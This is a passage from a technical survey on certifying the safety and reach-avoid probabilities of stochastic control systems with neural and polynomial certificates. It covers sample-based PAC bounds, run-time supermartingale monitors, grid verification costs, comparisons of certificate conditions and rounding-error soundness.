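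A second theorem gives a partial converse. If a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss goes to zero as the cells shrink, provided the bounds become exact in the limit. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a network.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of cells. The algorithm keeps a separate partition for each condition, splits only the cells with the largest violations, and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the condition by a wide margin. It usually starts from a network trained on samples. The researchers compared it with the 2025 method after removing that method's training and checks for staying in the target. The certificates had two hidden sigmoid layers, the first with 64 units and the second with 16 or 64. The table gives averages over five runs for a reach-avoid probability of 0.95. GBM stands for geometric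 Brownian motion, and a dash marks a case the researchers skipped.

| System | 2025 method: seconds | 2025 method: cells | Training on bounds: seconds | Training on bounds: cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 129 | 49,306 | 423 | 9,227 |
| GBM, 2 variables | 54 | 92,911 | 14 | 607 |
| GBM, 3 variables | out of memory | 434,186 | 640 | 7,319 |
| GBM, 4 variables | – | – | 4,241 | 61,228 |
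| GBM, 5 variables | – | – | 114,282 | 342,208 |

Training on bounds needed far fewer cells in both two-variable cases, but it took more than three times as long on the pendulum. The five-variable case took almost 32 hours, 27 times as long as the four-variable one.

Geometric Brownian motion is also an easy test of the generator condition. With the printed parameters, applying the generator to the sum of squares V = x₁² + … + x_n² gives −2.96V in every dimension. V fails as a certificate only because it separates the sets badly. In two dimensions, it reaches 6,050 on the initial set and is as low as 6,400 on the unsafe set, which proves a probability of only about 5 percent. The neural certificate needs a much larger ratio between its minimum on the unsafe set and its maximum on the initial set, while still satisfying the decrease condition.

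### Training the controller as well

The policy affects only the generator term of the loss, so the same gradient descent can train it along with the certificate. The method produced controllers with a certified reach-avoid probability of 0.95 for four systems:

| System | Controller | Seconds | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 8 hidden units | 291 | 3,944 |
| GBM with a target away from the origin, 2 variables | 16 hidden units | 342 | 1,681 |
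| Lorenz system, 3 variables | linear feedback | 14,176 | 68,502 |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, 3 variables | 64 hidden units | 82,071 | 167,411 |

The Lorenz system is chaotic even without noise, and the aircraft has to change from near-hover to forward flight. All four controllers succeeded in every simulation. The pendulum took less time than in the verification experiment, but the fixed controller there was also much larger, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of joint training.

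In the Lorenz and aircraft equations as printed, a single noise source drives all three variables, so GV, the generator applied to V, should include the mixed second derivatives of V. The paper's general formula includes them, but its appendix derives only the unmixed ones. If the code also omits the mixed derivatives, these two certificates need rechecking, unless the printed equations are shorthand for three independent noise sources, in which case the mixed terms are zero.

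For systems with too many variables to partition, the paper offers a second scheme. It first trains the whole network on samples, then freezes everything except the last layer. V and GV are both linear in the last layer's weights, so the conditions at N sampled states become linear inequalities, and a linear program finds the weights that maximise the level on the unsafe set. If d is the number of last-layer parameters and

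N ≥ 2 · (log(1/δ) + d)/ϵ,

then with confidence 1 − δ, a newly sampled state violates the conditions with probability at most ϵ. The number of state variables does not appear in this formula.

With a million samples, the ten-variable GBM took 94 seconds and gave a reach-avoid bound of 0.999994, with ϵ = 0.00013 and δ = 10⁻⁹. The bound holds only if the conditions also hold in the part of the state space that the samples may have missed. In ten dimensions, that part can be wide despite its small volume, since a cube with sides about 40 percent as long as the domain's fits within this ϵ. Without the final adjustment of the last layer, at least one sampled state violated a condition in every case.

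### When a certificate must exist

A search for a certificate can fail even if the property is true. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, rules out one possible reason, that no certificate of the required form exists. The paper, from September 2026, uses a function v that estimates success instead of danger. In the simplest case, for a threshold p and some α > 0, the conditions are:

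- v(x) ≥ p at every initial state.
- Gv(x) ≥ α · v(x) between the target and the edge of the safe set.
- v(x) ≤ 1 on the edge of the target, and v(x) ≤ 0 on the edge of the safe set.

To see why they are sufficient, we can stop the system at the time τ when it reaches either edge. The second condition implies that the expected value of e^(−αt) · v(X_t) cannot decrease before then. So v(x0) is at most the mean of e^(−ατ) · v(X_τ), which is at most the probability of ending at the target.

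The new result is the converse. If the true probability is strictly above p at every initial state, some polynomial v satisfies the conditions. The proof starts from a discounted success probability,

v_α(x) = E[e^(−ατ) if the target comes first, and 0 otherwise].

This function equals 1 on the boundary of the target and 0 on the boundary of the safe set, and it satisfies Gv_α = α · v_α in between. As α tends to zero, it rises to the true success probability, so for a small enough α it still exceeds p on the whole initial set. Lowering it slightly makes all the inequalities strict. A polynomial close enough to the lowered function, including in its first and second derivatives, then satisfies them too.

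The same function also gives a certificate V = 1 − v_α that meets the 2025 reach-avoid conditions, provided the level for the unsafe set is slightly below 1. The generator of V is −α · v_α, which is negative wherever success is possible, and V is below 1 − p on the initial set and equal to 1 at the edge of the safe set. Smooth networks can approximate both a function and its derivatives, so a large enough network should also work, although Xue proves only the polynomial case.

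The theorem assumes that the safe set is bounded, the sets have smooth boundaries, and the noise acts in every direction at every state between the target and the edge of the safe set. The benchmarks above do not meet the last assumption. The pendulum's noise acts only on its velocity, and in geometric Brownian motion a variable's noise vanishes when that variable is zero. Box-shaped sets also violate the smoothness assumption because they have corners.

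For polynomial dynamics and sets described by polynomial inequalities, Xue proves that sum-of-squares optimisation finds a certificate at some finite degree, but does not determine that degree. One of the two test systems is the continuous example running at twice the speed, with a target of |x| ≤ 0.1, a safe set of |x| < 1 and initial states from 0.7 to 0.9. The exact success probability from a positive state x is (1 − x⁵)/(1 − 0.1⁵), which is lowest at the initial state 0.9, where it is about 0.4095. Polynomials of degree 4 certified 0.35 but not 0.4, while degree 8 certified 0.408. On the other system, which has two variables and an exact probability of about 0.9846, certifying 0.98 required degree 14.

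The solver is less reliable when it reports that there is no certificate. For one setting of α in the first example, it found a certificate for p = 0.3 at degree 8 but reported none at degree 10. Every polynomial allowed at degree 8 is also allowed at degree 10, so the failure must be numerical.

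## Testing the condition with samples and at run time

The proofs in the previous sections depend on a known noise model, and most also need a partition of the whole state space. If the noise distribution is unknown or the space is too large to cover, samples can still support a weaker claim, which involves two probabilities. The first is the probability that the system fails, which a reach-avoid certificate for p = 0.99 bounds at 1 percent. The second is the probability that the test accepts an invalid certificate because of unlucky samples. Drawing more samples reduces only the second probability.

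### How many samples one state needs

Take a single state x and a certificate V with values between 0 and 1. We estimate the expected next value by the mean of V over N independently sampled next states. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that this sample mean is too low by t or more:

P(sample mean ≤ E[V(x')] − t) ≤ e^(−2Nt²).

To keep this chance below δ, we need N ≥ log(1/δ)/(2t²). For an accuracy of t = 0.1 and an error probability of one in a million, that is about 690 samples. Reducing δ further adds few samples because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Improving the accuracy to t = 0.01 takes 100 times as many samples.

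To test 10,000 states with the same total error probability of one in a million, we can allow each test an error probability of one in ten billion, because the chance that any test is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities. Each state then needs about 1,150 samples, for a total of about 11.5 million.

The sample size does not depend on the number of noise variables, unlike the number of noise cells. With a single noise variable, however, cells work much better. In the running example, two cells overestimate the expectation outside the target by exactly 0.05. Sampling to an accuracy of 0.05 takes about 2,760 draws, or 110 if we use the bound that the noise changes V(x') by at most 0.2 there.

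Hoeffding's inequality also requires us to fix V before drawing the samples, since a network trained on them may overfit to them. A learner-verifier loop therefore needs fresh samples in every round, and we have to divide the total allowed error probability among the rounds.

Even with perfect estimates at all 10,000 states, V could rise in expectation at states between them. To rule this out, we can add t to the sample mean and apply the grid test with its margin τK. The result covers every state with confidence 1 − δ. But this still requires a full grid, and K includes a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which we may not know.

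### Unknown noise, known dynamics

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only for the disturbances and handles the states algebraically. It assumes that the dynamics f are known and continuous, and that the disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution on a bounded set. The data are M recorded disturbances. Because f is known, the method can apply each one at every state, not only at the state where it was recorded.

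The guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC). With confidence at least 1 − δ, the system stays in the safe set for a given number of steps with at least a stated probability. The confidence accounts for chance in which disturbances are recorded. If many engineers each recorded M disturbances, we would expect at most a fraction δ of them to get a false guarantee.

The first method looks for a polynomial h that is positive only at safe states. For some γ between 0 and 1, it requires

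h(f(x, d)) ≥ γ · h(x) at every safe state x and for every recorded disturbance d.

If h(x) is positive and d satisfies this condition, h is also positive at the next state, so the system is still safe. Sum-of-squares optimisation finds the m coefficients of h and proves the condition at every safe state.

A new disturbance could still violate the condition. To see how likely that is, imagine M + 1 recorded disturbances and leave out one at random. The optimisation problem is convex, and at most m of the disturbances determine its solution. Leaving out any other disturbance does not change the solution, which therefore satisfies the condition for the omitted one too. So the average chance of a violation is at most m/(M + 1). A sharper result, from a method called the scenario approach, adds the confidence level. If

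M ≥ 2 · (log(1/δ) + m)/q,

then with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance violates the condition at any safe state with probability at most q. The chance that k disturbances in a row all satisfy it is at least (1 − q)^k, which is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for k steps from any state where h is positive. *Training with Hard Constraints* applied the same formula to sampled states instead of disturbances.

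A degree-4 polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, so the formula requires about 4,400 disturbances for q = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. The safety bound is then 0.951 for five steps but only 0.37 for a hundred.

Wu and colleagues also derive a sample size from the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of functions can produce. This bound covers families for which the optimisation is not convex, but it requires about 66,000 disturbances in the same example. The guarantee is also weaker, because the confidence applies to each state separately. Suppose there are 1,000 states and every recording gives a false guarantee for exactly one, chosen at random. The guarantee for each state then holds with confidence 99.9 percent, but no recording gives correct guarantees for all the states. Since a path visits many states, this guarantee covers only one step.

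In the first benchmark, the safe set is a disc. A baseline that requires the condition to hold for every possible disturbance found no usable polynomial of degree 4 or 6, and its degree-8 polynomial was positive on 45 percent of the disc. The sampled method, which uses recorded disturbances, found a degree-4 polynomial that was positive on 65 percent of the disc with q = 0.01. The computation took 463 seconds because each recorded disturbance adds a constraint. On a system with six state variables, the sampled method took 109 seconds to find a polynomial that was positive on 97 percent of the safe set, while the baseline found no usable polynomial. But q was 0.1 there, so the bound for five steps is only 0.59. On three other benchmarks, neither method found a usable polynomial.

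These guarantees may need more samples than the researchers used. The optimisation problem, as printed, uses the same auxiliary polynomial for every disturbance to restrict the condition to the safe set. If the code does the same, that polynomial's coefficients also count towards m, but the formula counts only those of h. Using a separate auxiliary polynomial for each disturbance would avoid this undercount.

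### Sampling the expectation itself

The second method uses a stochastic barrier function B with growth bound β. It replaces the expected next value of B with the mean over the recorded disturbances plus an allowance t. The optimiser chooses B after seeing the data, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed function does not apply. Wu and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise, and obtain

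M ≥ (U/t)² · (2R + √(2 · log(1/δ)))².

U bounds the size of the coefficient vector, and R bounds the size of the monomial vector it multiplies. The derivation assumes that B lies between −U and U, but B can reach U · R, so the square root should also have a factor R. Even with R = 1, the smallest possible value for a polynomial with a constant term, the settings U = 8, t = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require about 21 million disturbances.

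The resulting bound on the probability of staying safe, 1 − β − B(x), covers only one step, and its confidence again applies to each state separately. We could get such a guarantee without a barrier by applying the recorded disturbances at x and counting how often the next state is safe. In one benchmark, the method certified a one-step safety probability of 0.957 for a particular state with 99.9 percent confidence. Sampling 159 next states and finding them all safe would prove the same claim. A barrier becomes useful when it covers many steps, but Wu and colleagues leave that case to future work for general nonlinear systems.

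They also computed barriers with the true distribution for comparison. In every benchmark, the average of β + B(x) was higher with sampled disturbances by almost exactly the allowance t, so nearly all of the loss came from the allowance rather than from errors in the sample mean.

All the experiments use polynomial dynamics and barriers. The theory based on Rademacher complexity extends to neural networks with bounded weights, but a neural barrier would need another verifier to check the sampled condition at every state.

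### Monitoring without noise

A PAC guarantee assumes that future disturbances follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it no longer applies if, for example, a drone moves to a windier site. A run-time monitor checks the certificate while the system operates, and it only has to check states that the system visits or is about to visit.

Without noise, two consecutive observations are almost enough to check the condition at a state. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) estimates the certificate's rate of change by dividing the change in its value between the two observations by the elapsed time. The error of this estimate gets smaller as the time step does. When the monitor finds a violation, it adds the state to the training data for the policy and the certificate.

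In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify the certificate while the system runs. At each observation, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time, and a verifier checks the certificate over that region. Suppose observations are s seconds apart and a fail-safe needs r seconds to act. Each check must finish within s seconds and cover the 2s + r seconds after the observation. The first s seconds pass during the check itself, the next s pass before the following result arrives, and the last r leave time for the fail-safe.

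If the check passes, it proves the condition for the part of the run it covers. If it fails, the monitor issues a warning, which may be a false alarm because the system might never reach the violating state.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the reduction in points with a grid of 1/100 spacing, which needs 100^d points to cover a unit cube in d dimensions but only about 100 to cover a single path of length one. The actual reduction is smaller because the predicted region has as many dimensions as the state space. In six dimensions, a region with sides of length 0.1 still needs about a million points, compared with a trillion for the full cube.

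### Betting against the certificate

With noise, a valid certificate can rise in any single step, so one increase proves nothing. The monitor also cannot return to the same state and draw again, because it sees only one run. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, solve this by combining evidence from different states. After each step from x_n to x_(n+1), their monitor computes a score,

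W_n = (V(x_(n+1)) − V(x_n) + ε)/b_n.

Here ε is the decrease the certificate requires. The monitor sets b_n before observing the next state, and b_n must be large enough that the score cannot fall below −1. If the expected-decrease condition holds at x_n, the expected score is at most zero.

The monitor then places imaginary bets that the scores will be positive. It starts with a wealth of 1. At each step, it chooses a stake λ_n between 0 and 1 from past observations and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ_n · W_n. As long as the condition holds, the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale under any betting strategy, so by the maximal inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. This bound holds for a run of any length, whereas the error probabilities of a Hoeffding test repeated after every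 step would add up.

In the paper's example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target or slips back by the same distance at each step, and V is its distance to the target. If the robot slips with probability 1/4, V falls by 0.005 per step on average, exactly the required decrease. With b_n = 0.02, the score is −1/4 for a forward step and 3/4 for a slip. With a stake of one half, a forward step multiplies the wealth by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375, so the average factor is exactly 1 at this slip probability. If the slip probability rises to 1/2, the average factor is 1.125, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

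### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the condition failed at some state the system visited. If the condition holds at every state the system visits, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most δ. The probability that the certificate is invalid after an alarm also depends on how likely a violation was beforehand, so with δ = 0.05 it need not be 0.95.

δ is also not the probability that the system fails. Suppose a slope raises the robot's slip probability to 0.3125. The robot still advances by 0.00375 per step on average and will reach its target, but an alarm would be correct because the required decrease of 0.005 no longer holds.

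If there is no alarm, the certificate may still be invalid at states the system has not visited, or the violation may be too small to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues bound the detection time for a violation that lasts. If the expected score is at least μ at every step and scores never exceed 1, a monitor with stake μ/2 misses the violation with probability at most η after

(8/μ²) · log(1/(δ · ρ · η))

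steps, where ρ is the wealth available to this betting strategy when the violation starts. For μ = 0.01, δ = η = 0.05 and ρ = 1, this is about 480,000 steps.

The detection time depends strongly on b_n. In the example, b_n = 0.02 relies on the robot's known step size. Without that information, the monitor could use b_n = V(x_n), because V cannot be negative. At a distance of 5 from the target, this b_n is 250 times as large, so the scores are 250 times smaller and the bound on the detection time is 62,500 times larger.

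### Experiments with changed dynamics

Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways for the monitor to choose the stake from past scores: weighting all scores equally, favouring recent ones, or favouring those from states near the current one. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm at the alarm level of 20. Where at least half did, the median number of observations until detection is in brackets. LQR is a standard linear controller.

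| Change to the system | Steps that violate the condition | Mean score at those steps | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 25% | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% less heating | 38% | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, frequent inflow bursts | 11% | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| LQR, 5% weaker feedback | 100% | 0.010 | 19 | 12 | 16 |
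| LQR, 20% weaker feedback | 100% | 0.038 | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails only in part of the state space, and the average score over a whole run is negative, so a monitor that weights all scores equally has little to gain by betting. A monitor that gives more weight to scores from nearby states can limit its bets to regions where earlier scores were positive. With 5 percent weaker feedback, the LQR system violates the condition at every step, but most runs of up to 32,768 observations ended without an alarm. In separate synthetic tests, favouring recent scores worked better than favouring nearby states for faults that occurred once and then disappeared.

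The researchers also monitored 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates from the experiments of Badings and colleagues, each under three strengths of disturbance. When the monitor tested only that the certificate does not rise in expectation, it raised an alarm in 43 percent of runs if it favoured nearby states, and in about 11 percent with either alternative. To get longer runs, the researchers had made the systems' movements 20 times smaller and weakened some controllers. Nobody has verified the certificates for these altered dynamics, even without the added disturbances, so it is unknown how many alarms were correct, and the percentages are not detection rates.

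## What limits network size and state dimension

Unlike a run-time monitor, a proof has to cover every state, and the number of calculations this takes limits how many state variables a verifier can handle.

### The cost of one pass

If a verifier divides both the states and the noise into cells, one pass costs

(number of state cells) × (number of noise cells) × (cost of one bound).

Suppose the state space is a cube with d variables and sides of length 1, and every state must lie within 1-norm distance τ of a grid state. Badings and colleagues use boxes that extend τ/d from their centre along each axis, which puts the corners at a distance of exactly τ. Each box is 2τ/d wide, so the cube needs (d/(2τ))^d of them. With r noise variables and k cells for each, the verifier computes

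(d/(2τ))^d · k^r

bounds. For τ = 0.01, there are 10,000 state cells in two dimensions, 3.4 million in three and 1.6 billion in four. If every state variable has its own noise variable with 12 cells, the numbers of bounds are 1.4 million, 5.8 billion and 33 trillion. Part of this growth comes from the 1-norm, which adds up the differences along all the axes, so the boxes have to become narrower as d increases.

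The table lists the counts the formula gives for the first grid in four of the logarithmic experiments. They are upper limits, because the verifier skips the decrease test in the target and wherever the certificate is above the unsafe level.

| System | State variables | First mesh size | State cells | Noise cells | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.01 | 90,000 | 144 | 13 million |
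| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 576 | 23 million |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 0.04 | 422,000 | 216 | 91 million |
| Drone | 4 | 0.06 | 1.2 million | 144 | 180 million |

The totals grow slowly only because the settings become coarser. With the linear system's mesh size and its 12 cells per noise variable, the triple integrator would need 47 billion bounds, about 500 times as many as in the table. The drone also needs fewer bounds because it has only two noise variables for its four state variables.

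A coarse first grid works if only a few cells need refinement. The verifier uses the size of the violation in each failing cell to calculate how finely to split it. It divides each side of the cell by at most 10 in two dimensions, 4 in three and 2 in four, so one failing cell becomes at most 100, 64 or 16 new ones.

If the smallest decrease that the noise bound guarantees at any state is m, the original grid test requires a mesh size τ with τK < m. A uniform grid in d dimensions then needs more than (dK/(2m))^d cells per unit volume. Doubling K multiplies the number of cells needed by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four.

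### Three sources of conservatism

Even with a good policy, a certificate can fail verification or prove too low a probability. The cause may be the certificate itself, including the condition it has to satisfy, in which case finer cells do not help. In the `repulse100` program, for example, the solver checked the neural certificate exactly, but the certificate's failure bound was still far too high. The remedies are a different condition, a more flexible network or more training.

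Looseness in the bound on the expected next value also limits network size and state dimension. More noise cells, linear bounds that use the mean of the noise, and exact formulas all tighten the bound. The generator condition in continuous time avoids this looseness.

The third reason is the loss in going from checked states to all states. Finer grids, tighter Lipschitz constants and linear bounds over boxes reduce this loss. Logarithmic certificates also reduce it because they can be flatter.

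A user can often tell why a grid state fails by comparing three numbers at that state: the decrease estimated from samples, the decrease guaranteed by the noise bound, and the required decrease τK. If the sampled decrease is clearly negative, the certificate or the policy has to change. If the sampled decrease is positive but the guaranteed decrease is not, the verifier needs more noise cells. If the guaranteed decrease is positive but below τK, a finer mesh will work, though adding noise cells may take less computation.

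In the running example at x = 0.22, with K = 5, a mesh size of 0.01 and one noise cell, the true decrease is 0.11, but the guaranteed decrease is 0.01, which is below the required 0.05. A second noise cell doubles the work and raises the guaranteed decrease to 0.06, which is enough. Keeping one noise cell would instead require a mesh size below 0.002, and so more than five times as many grid states.

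### Comparing certificate conditions

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compared several conditions for proving that a system reaches a target safely. The differences are easiest to see if we replace the certificate V, which measures danger, with a function h that estimates the probability of success. It must be at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. At the remaining safe states, the conditions differ in how much h must grow on average:

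| Condition | Requirement at safe states outside the target |
|---|---|
| Plain | E[h(x')] ≥ h(x) |
| Discounted | E[h(x')] ≥ h(x)/λ, for some λ between 0 and 1 |
| RASM, with h = 1 − (1 − p)V | E[h(x')] ≥ h(x) + (1 − p)ε |

The plain condition does not prove that the system reaches the target. If a system never moves, we can set h to 1 on the initial set and 0 outside the safe set, and the condition holds even though the system never reaches the target. The condition is sufficient if we already know that the system cannot stay outside both the target and the unsafe set forever. Under that assumption it is also necessary, so a suitable h exists whenever the true probability of reaching the target safely is at least p from every initial state.

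The discounted condition needs no such assumption. Until the system reaches the target or leaves the safe set, the mean of λ^k · h(x_k) cannot decrease. Paths that stay in the safe set forever without reaching the target contribute nothing to this mean in the limit, because h is bounded and λ^k tends to zero. So h at the initial state is at most the probability of success. For a single initial state and any threshold strictly below the true probability, a suitable h and λ exist. Whether one pair works for a whole set of initial states is an open question.

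A RASM must make the same minimum progress everywhere, whereas the progress required by the discounted condition shrinks to zero as h does, which happens as V approaches the unsafe level. Cao and colleagues prove that every RASM gives an h that satisfies a version of the discounted condition restricted to states where h is not negative, so at least as many certificates satisfy this version as satisfy the RASM condition.

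An older approach uses two functions, a barrier to show that the state stays safe forever and a ranking function to show that it reaches the target. This approach fails for many systems with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, because the state eventually leaves the set with probability one. Such a system may still reach its target before leaving the set, but the barrier cannot prove a positive probability of staying safe forever.

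The RASM theorem assumes that noise can never move the state out of the region where V is defined, because the expected next value would then be undefined. Cao and colleagues suggest extending V by giving it a value of at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the region, so that leaving it counts as failure. The neural barrier functions of Mathiesen and colleagues need the same fix.

One experiment used a Lipschitz-based verifier and at most ten rounds to train small networks for a linear system with two state variables and p = 0.8. The table gives times in seconds, with a dash where the loop found no certificate. The multiplicative RASM requires E[V(x')] ≤ γ · V(x) for some γ < 1 and a positive lower bound on V outside the target.

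| Condition | Hidden layers 4 × 4 | Hidden layers 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety and arrival functions | – | – |
| Plain | – | 33 |
| RASM | – | 31 |
| Multiplicative RASM | – | 14 |
| Discounted | 22 | 33 |
| Discounted, restricted | 14 | 29 |

With the smaller networks, only the discounted conditions worked, so a less demanding condition can make up for a smaller network. This evidence is limited because it comes from one easy system and the training is heuristic. On two polynomial benchmarks, the neural loop failed with every condition the researchers tried, while sum-of-squares optimisation found polynomial certificates.

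### Certificates that change over time

A certificate that does not depend on time can poorly approximate the probability of reaching a target by a deadline. In the running example, a system at x = 0.4 is outside the target, and its probability of reaching it is 0 with no steps left, 0.5 with one step left, and about 0.94 with two. The certificate has only one value at x = 0.4, so it cannot be close to all three probabilities.

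Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a separate function R_i for each number i of remaining steps. Without the slack terms that make the optimisation easier, each R_i must be at most 1 on the target and at most 0 on the unsafe set, and R_0 must also be at most 0 at every other state outside the target. At safe states outside the target, the functions must satisfy

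R_i(x) ≤ E[R_(i−1)(x')].

By induction, R_i(x) is at most the probability of reaching the target safely within i steps. The slack terms let smooth functions approximate the jump at the edge of the target. The method subtracts these slack terms from the final probability.

The certificates in the paper are polynomials, and finding all H + 1 together can take up to (H + 1)³ times as long as finding one, a factor of 1,331 for ten steps. But each polynomial can have a lower degree, which saves some of that time. Mazouz and colleagues likewise criticise neural RASMs for needing large networks because one function has to serve for all times. A neural version could use one small network per step. Since each condition involves only two neighbouring functions, a verifier could check the conditions in H separate passes.

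The paper also presents a certificate with a single function for all steps, but the printed theorem is wrong because it has no counterpart to the requirement on R_0. The motionless system is a counterexample. A function that is 1 on the initial set and 0 on the unsafe set meets all the printed conditions without slack, so the theorem gives this system a success probability of 1. The paper describes the RASM as a special case of this certificate, but a RASM has the margin ε, which rules out a motionless system. The proof for the time-varying certificate does not have this flaw.

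### Why a larger network can be harder to verify

The direct increase in computation from a larger network is moderate. A certificate with two inputs and three hidden layers of 128 units has about 33,000 weights, so IBP takes about 66,000 multiplications per box. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of multiplications, and adding another layer of the same width increases it by about half. CROWN's running time grows faster, by a factor of eight when the width doubles and four when the depth doubles.

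Looser bounds can require far more computation, because they increase the number of cells. Any number z equals relu(z) − relu(−z), so we can add a hidden layer to a network without changing its output. If we add three such layers in front of the network for |x|, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants doubles with each one, from 2 to 16, although the network's true constant is still 1. The original grid test then needs a mesh eight times finer, which means 64 times as many cells in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in four.

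Better Lipschitz bounds reduce this effect but do not eliminate it. With averaged activations, adding one redundant layer to the |x| network raises the bound from 1 to 2. That is half the ordinary product but twice the true value. The 2022 pendulum experiments with neural dynamics showed that linear relaxations also lose accuracy with depth.

Training also changes how steep a network is. For the pendulum, Badings and colleagues computed Lipschitz bounds of 11 for the certificate at p = 0.8 and 120 at p = 0.999999, with the same architecture. On a uniform grid, this elevenfold increase in the bound would require about 120 times as many cells if the decrease stayed the same. The actual time rose only from 77 to 137 seconds. Local refinement helps limit the increase, and the steeper certificate can also decrease more per step.

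Very small networks can also fail, as those with hidden layers of four units did. A useful certificate needs enough units to take the right shape and weights that allow tight bounds. Penalizing Lipschitz constants and training on the verifier's bounds are both meant to produce this combination. Because the weights affect how tight the bounds are, the number of units alone is a poor guide to how hard a certificate is to verify.

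### The verifiers side by side

The table lists the strongest results for the main neural verifiers. It does not rank the verifiers, because the results are for different systems, noise levels, properties and time limits.

| Verifier | Certificate's hidden layers | State variables | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid test, RSM | 128 | 2 | arrival with probability 1 | 3 to 9 minutes |
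| Grid test, RASM | 128, 128 | 2 | reach-avoid, 0.967 | within 3 hours |
| Grid test, logarithmic RASM | 128, 128, 128 | 3 | reach-avoid, 0.999999 | 8 minutes |
| Grid test, logarithmic RASM | two layers | 4 | reach-avoid, 0.9999 (5 of 10 seeds) | within 90 minutes |
| Linear bounds, barrier | 128, 128, 128 | 2 | safe for ten steps, 0.99997 | a few hours |
| Exact expectation and Z3 | up to 4 units per layer | mostly 1 or 2 | safe forever, 0.983 | 19 seconds |
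| Generator, training on bounds | 64 and 16 or 64 | 5 | reach-avoid, 0.95 | 32 hours |

The experiments also ran on different hardware. Lechner and colleagues used four processor cores and a consumer graphics card for the results in the first row. The logarithmic results come from a server with a 24-core processor, 512 GB of memory and an RTX 4090 graphics card. Neustroev and colleagues ran the earlier continuous-time verifier on a laptop.

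The five-variable result is for geometric Brownian motion, an easy system. Only the grid-test rows involve neural controllers, and the results in those rows became unreliable at four state variables.

### Splitting a task into edges

Some tasks are hard to certify because a single function has to guide the system around many obstacles. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić and colleagues split such a task into a graph of reach-avoid problems. Each edge leads from one region to the next and has its own policy and certificate.

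Suppose a robot must go from region A to region B and then to region C. The certificate for the first edge proves that the robot reaches B safely with probability at least p₁ from every state in A. The certificate for the second edge proves that it reaches C safely with probability at least p₂ from every state in B. The second guarantee applies wherever the robot enters B, because the noise from then on is independent of the past. The robot therefore completes both edges safely with probability at least p₁ · p₂. For a longer path, we multiply the lower bounds for all its edges.

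Edge probabilities multiply along a path, so longer paths require a higher probability on each edge. For an overall probability of 0.9 over ten equally reliable edges, each edge needs about 0.9895. An ordinary RASM must then reach 95 on the unsafe set instead of 10. A logarithmic certificate only has to reach 4.6 instead of 2.3, so the two methods should combine well.

The multiplicative RASM, which Žikelić and colleagues introduced in the same paper, can also partly offset this. Suppose V starts at 1 or less, rises by at most c per step and must reach a level L for the system to be unsafe. Reaching L then takes at least N = ⌈(L − 1)/c⌉ steps. Until the system reaches the target or V reaches L, V(x_n)/γ^n is a nonnegative supermartingale, so the failure probability is at most γ^N/L instead of 1/L. With L = 10, c = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, N is 18 and the bound falls from 0.1 to about 0.04.

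Splitting a task does not reduce the number of state variables, so the computation needed for each edge still grows exponentially with d. Splitting helps by giving each certificate a smaller region and a simpler shape. In Badings and colleagues' linear system, the final certificate's Lipschitz bound was more than six times as large for the layout with obstacles in the way, which suggests that shape matters considerably.

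### Rounding errors and software bugs

The proofs in this field use real numbers, but most of the software uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. A verifier that computes an upper bound this way can return a value below the true bound. Interval software can prevent this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down.

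*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a verifier can correctly enclose a network's exact output and still miss the output that the deployed program computes, which depends on the order and precision of its operations. The paper constructs networks that change their behaviour based on these details, and every verifier tested gave wrong results on them.

If the deployed action differs from the verified one by at most η, the certificate's next value changes by at most L_V · L_f · η, and the verifier can allow for this by adding that amount to the required decrease. This works for an ordinary policy but not for one designed to exploit rounding, because η could then be large.

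The stochastic grid tests, as published, do not allow for rounding error. The learned logarithmic certificates take values up to about 75, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000008 apart. The training loss used by Badings and colleagues requires a surplus of 0.01 beyond the mesh margin, which would usually be enough to absorb such errors. But their test accepts any surplus above zero, so a state may pass with almost none. Requiring a small fixed surplus in the verifier, larger than a proven bound on the rounding error, would fix this with little downside.

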